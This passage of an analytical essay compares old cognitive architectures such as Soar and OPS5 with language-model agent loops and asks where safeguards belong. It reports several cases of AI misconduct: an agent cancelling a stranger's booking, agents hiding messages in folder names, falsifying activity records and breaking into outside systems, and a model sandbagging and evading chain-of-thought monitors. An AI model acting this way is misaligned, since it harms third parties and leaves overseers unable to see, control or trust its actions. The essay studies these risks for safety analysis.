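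Fan and Lan found at least one mechanism at D3 or D4 for nine of the ten architectures. The exception was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system whose components worked on a shared partial solution. Its best match reached D2. The rebuilt mechanisms include learned memory management, recovery from specific types of error, reusable skills and scheduling of computing resources. Most of the deeper examples are specialized research prototypes. The general frameworks can save and resume a run, but they don't determine when an agent should abandon a goal or what it should learn from a failure.

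Fan and Lan argue that the older architectures are now most useful for how they combined mechanisms. They found five combinations missing:

- Memory: ease of recall, retrieval time and usefulness for the next action jointly determine what enters the context, as in ACT-R.
- Failure: a typed impasse leads to a protected substate, whose result becomes a reusable rule, as in Soar.
- Attention: pieces of information compete for a small shared workspace, every component receives the winner, and the outcome affects later competitions, as in LIDA, a model of human attention and consciousness.
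- Intention: a goal persists until set conditions call for reconsideration, and the system can change its method without silently changing the goal, as in BDI and MIDCA, an architecture that monitors its own reasoning.
- Uncertainty: one estimate follows a proposed action through planning and execution, and governs how much effort to spend, when to interrupt and when to stop. This draws on EPIC, which models the timing of human performance, and Sigma, which reasons with probabilities.

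A sixth candidate combined choosing skills, checking their results, repairing them and falling back on a new plan. They dropped it after finding that a system called GraSP already did all of this.

For knowledge compilation, Fan and Lan describe SkVM, which turns skills into compiled code, recompiles them after repeated failures and restores an earlier version if a change makes things worse. This goes further than what Wray and colleagues described the previous year. The accounts are compatible, though, because Fan and Lan recorded the deepest example they could find, while Wray and colleagues described mainstream practice.

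The codes are provisional. Fan and Lan say that a single coder assigned them and that a second author still had to recode every D3 and D4 result independently. At least one code is inconsistent. Their definitions use AIOS, a kind of operating system for agents, as an example of E4 in relation to EPIC, but their results list the same pair as E3. Fan and Lan also do not claim that the missing combinations would improve an agent, and a simpler mechanism might work as well.

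### Two hybrids with Soar

If the old controls are useful, one option is to keep Soar and have a language model supply the knowledge it lacks. *CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this to recommend films and local businesses. The language model, DeepSeek-V3, first wrote about 500 rules for Soar. Whenever Soar reached an impasse, the system sent the model a structured question with the user's history, the goal, the candidates and the type of impasse.

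In one example, Soar can't choose among several science fiction films. The model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user seems to like cyberpunk and the film belongs to that genre. The system converts these reasons into conditions and generalizes them into a rule that proposes a candidate if it belongs to a genre the user prefers. Next time, Soar can apply the rule without calling the model.

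Hu and colleagues tested CogRec on three public datasets. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right item was among the top ten recommendations.

| Method | MovieLens | Amazon movies | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar with about 20 hand-written rules | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 asked directly | 29.0 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT4Rec, an earlier language model method | 29.6 | 32.6 | 21.1 |
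| CogRec | 31.2 | 34.0 | 22.5 |

CogRec scored 4.1 to 9.1 percent higher than GPT4Rec, in relative terms, across all measures. In this table, its lead is about one and a half percentage points. With chunking on, CogRec also called the language model less often as it gained experience.

When Hu and colleagues turned chunking off, accuracy fell almost to the model's accuracy when asked directly. The system could still consult the model at every impasse, so if the learned rules only saved calls, accuracy should have changed little. The rules may have made the choices more consistent, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

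In ordinary chunking, Soar takes a new rule's conditions from the facts that its own rules tested, but CogRec takes them from the reasons the model gives, which may be incomplete. If two candidate films were cyberpunk, for example, the cyberpunk rule would propose both, and Soar would face another tie.

In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used language models to write Soar programs for water jug problems, such as measuring exactly one litre with unmarked jugs of three and five litres. One model call writes the rules, Soar runs them, and another call examines the run and suggests improvements for the next version. The researchers tested this on 100 problems, 30 of which they classed as hard.

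| Method | Problems solved, % | Hard problems solved, % | Average decision cycles when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written rules | 84 | 47 | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one example | 55 | 20 | 20,344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with NL2GenSym | 86 | 77 | 14 |
| Qwen, given one example | 66 | 47 | 20,670 |
| Qwen with NL2GenSym | 91 | 87 | 16 |

Without an example or feedback, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen produced a working program. NL2GenSym's main gain over the hand-written rules, which Yuan and colleagues had deliberately left unoptimized, was in speed. Its learned rules came fairly close to the shortest possible solutions, which averaged about eight cycles. NL2GenSym was more reliable only on hard problems. The hand-written rules solved all the others, while NL2GenSym missed a few of them.

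Many of the slow programs kept returning to earlier states, and Yuan and colleagues cut off any run after 500,000 cycles. Refraction couldn't prevent this, because filling or emptying a jug changes its contents. One program that NL2GenSym produced for jugs of seven and nine litres avoided the repetition by predicting the result of each move and rejecting any that led back to amounts that had already occurred. It took 17.5 cycles on average, against a minimum of 13.

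Neither hybrid shows that Soar's controls would improve an agent like Codex. CogRec compares its system with a model that answered in one go, without an agent loop, and NL2GenSym's finished programs don't call a model. The two hybrids do show that a model can take over some of the rule-writing that made systems such as R1 expensive.

### Would a stronger model need any of this?

A developer could reasonably skip all these controls and wait for better models. A capable enough model might detect when it is repeating itself, keep track of its goal without a to-do list and respond sensibly to each error. The controls might then not be worth building.

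Some evidence supports this view. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* counted 86 instances of step repetition with GPT-OSS-120B and 36 with Gemini-3-Flash, so the choice of model seems to make a large difference. Sinha and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering no longer became less accurate when their history was full of errors. In CogRec, too, most of the performance came from the model. DeepSeek-V3 alone was far better than Soar with a few hand-written rules, and combining them added only about two percentage points.

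Cemri and colleagues take the opposite position. *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes them as saying that better models will not fix every kind of failure, because even skilled individuals can fail in a badly structured organization. But according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of their study found that clearer roles and better coordination between agents were not enough. This result doesn't show whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the lack of controls that nobody had tried.

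With NL2GenSym's machinery, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 percent of the problems, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 55 percent without it. The machinery seems to have mattered more than the model's size, but the smaller model also had feedback from repeated runs, while the larger one had a single example. Giving both models the same feedback would show how much the difference in size still mattered.

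Whether a better model could make up for a missing control probably depends on the control. Better judgement could replace a typed impasse if the model can reliably tell one error from another, but it can't replace missing information. If a file changes after an agent has read it, even an excellent model can't learn this from the old copy in its context, so either the model has to check again or the harness has to report the change. Some mistakes, such as sending the same payment twice, are also serious enough that making them unlikely isn't sufficient. A harness that refuses to send a duplicate payment will prevent that mistake however good the model is.

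## Does the precedent undermine the claim that a model which only reacts is not an agent?

The case against that claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A single OPS5 rule firing, or a single call in a stateless agent loop, only reacts to its present input.
2. Rule firings that read and wrote a shared memory made up systems that pursued goals.
3. Agent loops share the features that made this possible. Something persists between steps, each step responds to it, and each response changes it.
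4. Therefore, the fact that every call only reacts does not show that the whole system lacks goals.

This conclusion means only that we can't infer that a system lacks goals from the fact that one of its parts only reacts. It leaves open whether any particular agent loop has goals. OPS5 and Soar are enough to refute that inference as a general rule, since one counterexample is sufficient. The comparison with agent loops matters because someone could accept the counterexample and still hold that language models are different.

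The claim can be about the model or about the system around it. If it is about the model, the precedent mildly supports it, because nobody would call a single rule such as find-colored-block an agent. A developer could truthfully say that a model keeps nothing between calls, but a user would learn very little from this about what the model will do in a harness with tools, files and a timer.

### Does a call only react?

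In the sense used so far, a stateless call is reactive whatever happens inside it. But people who call a model reactive often also mean that it isn't trying to do anything. Anyone can confirm this for the rule find-colored-block by reading it, but no one can check a trained network that way.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that training could put goals into a network. Learning to predict human text could plausibly lead a model to imitate human drives, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. The paper calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a stronger claim, that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more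 effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 breaking out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This example is ambiguous, because getting a test to work may also serve the assigned task.

If training puts a goal in a model's weights, the argument's conclusion has more support, because the model might act on that goal during a call as well as respond to one in memory. But the precedent then explains less, because the goal in the weights could return with every call, even after the harness had cleared the context.

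### Programmers supplied the old goals

People gave OPS5, Soar and R1 their final goals, so these systems show only that a series of reactions can pursue a goal through a long task, not that it can produce a final goal of its own. The argument needs only the first claim, because a system with an assigned goal still has a goal.

An agent pursuing an assigned goal can also choose a method nobody asked for. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an Australian case that ABC News reported. A man asked an OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man up to third. He immediately told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't restore the reservation.

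### Do opaque weights spoil the comparison?

Opacity makes it harder to check whether a model responds to a stated goal as an OPS5 rule does, but it doesn't rule out goals. People have goals, and the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that human planning also depends on connections between neurons that nobody can interpret.

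A more serious difference is that a model call can do much more than a single rule. An OPS5 rule contributes so little that the memory, the other rules and the selection procedure must account for most of the program's direction, whereas a model can work through a whole plan in one call before it returns a command. Some agent loops may therefore pursue goals mainly because of what happens within calls, while the loop only keeps the work going. Even in these systems, what is true of the part need not be true of the whole, but production systems are a better model of an arrangement like MAKER, where each call makes a single move.

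### Goals that people can read

The same precedent suggests, more hopefully, that if a system's goals are in its memory, people can read, edit and delete them. People could do all three with the block-storing program in OPS5.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar case for language agents, their term for systems that call a language model repeatedly and store beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals. The software records what the resident observes and has the model score memories for importance and draw general conclusions from them. The model then writes a plan for the day and revises it as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, decided to run for office, for reasons anyone could read in his file, and spent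 the day asking the others to vote for him.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design avoids some well-known failures of reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it based on the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. Researchers could tell a language agent in English to stack the bricks. In another experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when there were few chests to open. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language agent is unlikely to do this, because its language model has information about what keys are for.

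Later evidence partly contradicts Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes knew what a key is for but sometimes picked up a useless one anyway. However, it had no separate file of beliefs and desires, so it wasn't quite the design that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind.

They also estimate how their design could affect the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans with a wide range of goals. They start from probabilities given by Carlsmith, each of which assumes AGI and the rows above it.

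| Step towards catastrophe | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than AGI that seeks power | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

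The multiplication is correct, but the reductions are illustrative, not measured. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judged that the risk in two of the rows would fall "very substantially", and the middle column shows this as a tenfold reduction. The estimate also covers only loss of control. A criminal with access can edit any goal that the owner can edit, and the philosopher Yum has argued that making AI easier to align could increase misuse. Kirk-Giannini replies that the paper's central claim concerned misalignment.

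### Could the model hide a goal of its own?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an advanced model that develops its own goals and writes a Valentine's Day party plan that secretly serves those goals. They give two main reasons not to worry much about this. First, the model doesn't know that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone and no idea which answers would steer the agent. Second, its weights stay fixed during the run, so it could pursue a long plan only by storing information in the agent's memory, where the plan "would not be secret".

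The first reason doesn't hold for an agent like Codex. Its context describes its tools and the limits on its commands, so the model has plenty of information about what its outputs do. Developers also train some models in agent loops.

The second reason is better, and it follows from how production systems work. A component that retains nothing has to store its notes elsewhere, but people can't always read them. Part of Codex's memory, for instance, is encrypted. The agent can also keep notes outside the memory its designers gave it. A goal that training put into the weights needs no notes, because every call starts with it.

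According to Lu and Bengio, the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had found by May that they could leave messages for one another in the service that installed software packages for their tests. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, after heavy use had stopped it working, and this erased the messages. The agents then made a new message board by writing messages in folder names. An OPS5 program could also recreate a goal after someone deleted it, but a programmer could search for the rule responsible and remove it.

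An OpenAI team saw some of the communication in late May but didn't recognize what it meant. Even readable memory protects people only if someone reads the right part and understands it in time. Agents also found ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7 percent of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

### Does written reasoning show what a model is doing?

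Besides the stored goal, people can read much of the reasoning a model writes before it acts, known as its chain of thought. Developers run monitors that search this text for signs of misbehaviour. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that monitoring has become harder. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking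 text, and takes this as a sign that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can hide what it is doing, but not that it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning might also receive fewer flags, depending on how much the graders relied on the chain of thought and how much on the model's actions. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

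A model's control over its chain of thought matters because the text is good evidence of how the model reasons only if the model can't easily write something different. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on controlling its chain of thought, up from 16.1 percent for Sol. It also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", an internal loop that leaves less legible traces. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this technique. If the report is correct, part of the cycle has moved from the context, where people can read it, into the network.

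A goal in a model's context is only one influence on an opaque process, and the same process produces the chain of thought. Reading both is still useful. In one run before the Hugging Face attack, an agent wrote that breaking into outside systems was beyond its intended scope, that its task was impossible, and that it should continue because its peers were doing so. A monitor that caught this reasoning could have stopped the run. If the monitor had flagged nothing in another run, that would have been much weaker evidence that the run was safe.

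### Karnofsky's tool and Gwern's reply

Another way to get the benefits without the danger is to build AI that never acts. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization, for neglecting this option. He describes two programs that both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A "tool" then summarizes the calculation for a person, while an "agent" carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

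Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all software. The agent loop supports his view, but it also shows how small the separation may be. The system works as a tool if the harness displays the model's request for a command and waits, and as an agent if the harness runs the command, even though the model may be the same.

R1 doesn't fit easily with the view that a tool has no goals. It adapted its work to each order, yet it produced only diagrams, and technicians decided what to do with them. So a system can pursue a goal in its calculations and still leave the action to people. Karnofsky's proposal limits what a system may do to the world, which is valuable in itself, but he also expected a tool to have no motive to mislead its user. Whether that holds depends on how the system calculates. He was thinking of programs whose scoring step people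 wrote and could inspect, but training may give a language model aims that its developers didn't choose.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern doubts that people would leave such a system as a tool, and first gives an economic reason. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a decision takes, no improvement in the AI can make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the person now takes more than half the time, and the next tenfold improvement less than doubles the overall speed. Competitors who remove the person gain more as the AI improves. The person may also lose the skill needed to catch mistakes.

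Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to use outside memory will learn more efficiently than one that can't. An agent can also do whatever a tool can by taking no action, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it concerns performance, not safety.

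*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend the change. If someone asks an AI for the most effective plan within their resources, and the AI is one of those resources, the best plan may be to let it act. *AGI isn't just a technology* agrees with Gwern and finds it implausible that people will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI. Products such as Codex fit Gwern's forecast, but they don't prove that tools are unworkable, because developers can still require approval for selected commands.

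### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a different picture of advanced AI, in which people get general ability from many services that each do a limited task, including developing new services. Some services may be agents, but these agents are products within the system and do not drive it. Drexler argues that a collection of services, even highly intelligent ones, is not equivalent to one agent that maximizes a single measure.

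Production systems are consistent with this. R1 pursued goals without maximizing anything. But its limited rules could pursue those goals together because they shared a memory, so whether bounded services stay bounded may depend on what they share. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to work independently, but a package service gave them a common memory. Drexler recommends restricting information and resources at the boundaries between systems, and he lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

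### A predictor with no stake in the answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a model designed from the start to have no goals. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities, and people could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do.

The 2026 version separates a Predictor from the scaffold, the code around it that turns its answers into decisions. Two features are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor:

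- Its training data records who said what. "Company X stated that its product is safe" counts as a fact about the company, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question. The Predictor should then learn to explain people's aims instead of adopting them.
- Its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The data stay fixed during training, and later events can enter only a future training run, as ordinary observations.

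The second feature addresses a problem that *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes. Once someone acts on a prediction, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome. A predictor scored against actual outcomes could, in principle, improve its score by choosing a self-fulfilling prediction.

Repeated querying is where this proposal meets the argument from production systems. The Predictor is stateless, so each answer only reacts. Bengio and colleagues don't infer from this that a system which uses it is harmless. They argue instead that serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many queries in a coordinated way, and that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that does so. Their bound is:

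P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training favours any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and a thousand for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, but nobody has measured them for a real system.

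A scaffold that stored the Predictor's answers and included them in later queries would provide the kind of shared memory that OPS5 rules use to coordinate. The 2025 proposal excludes persistent recurrence, internal or external, to help keep agency from emerging. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into explicit code that people can audit, and the Predictor checks proposed actions. Their guarantee does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds or of several interacting Predictors.

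This is the most careful version of the hopeful inference, because it tries to train a model whose goals would be in readable memory instead of assuming that they already are. But the scaffold may need a creative plan that no programmer can write in advance. If an ordinary language model supplies that plan, the plan may carry the model's implicit goals, and safety then depends on whether the Predictor detects them.

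### Where does a safeguard belong?

These positions lead to different places for a safeguard.

| Place | What a safeguard there does | Who relies on it most | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | prevents unwanted goals during training | Bengio and colleagues | nobody can yet read the weights well enough to check |
| Memory | lets people read, edit and delete goals and plans | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | the goal is in the weights, or the notes are elsewhere |
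| Loop | puts a decision between a proposed action and its execution | Karnofsky | the check is slow, or the checker misses something |
| Permission | limits which systems and operations an action can reach | Drexler | other software has flaws, or the work needs the access |

Gwern's argument applies mainly to the loop. If competition removes people from the decision, safeguards that depend on their approval will weaken, and safety will depend more on the model and on limits that software can enforce at full speed.

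The gym case shows why it matters where a safeguard is placed. Reading the agent's memory beforehand would have revealed only a harmless request. A better model might have recognized that cancelling a stranger's booking was wrong. A harness that required approval before any irreversible action would have let the user refuse. But the booking software could have prevented the harm by checking who owned the reservation, whatever the agent's goal or reasoning.

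Lu and Bengio recommend safeguards in all these places. In their design, a supervisory model and ordinary software checks assess each consequential action, and the harness can then allow it, add restrictions, request another plan, refer it to a person or switch to a safe fallback. They also suggest a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and writes nothing where the agent can read it. This restriction on writing makes sense if the agent is compared to a production system, because anything the agent can read back is part of its working memory.

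Three incidents at Anthropic show the difference between relying on a model and relying on permissions. Agents in security tests were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left their machines online, and they broke into the systems of three real organizations. An older model continued after recognizing that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. If the machines had been offline, the outcome would not have depended on either model's judgement.
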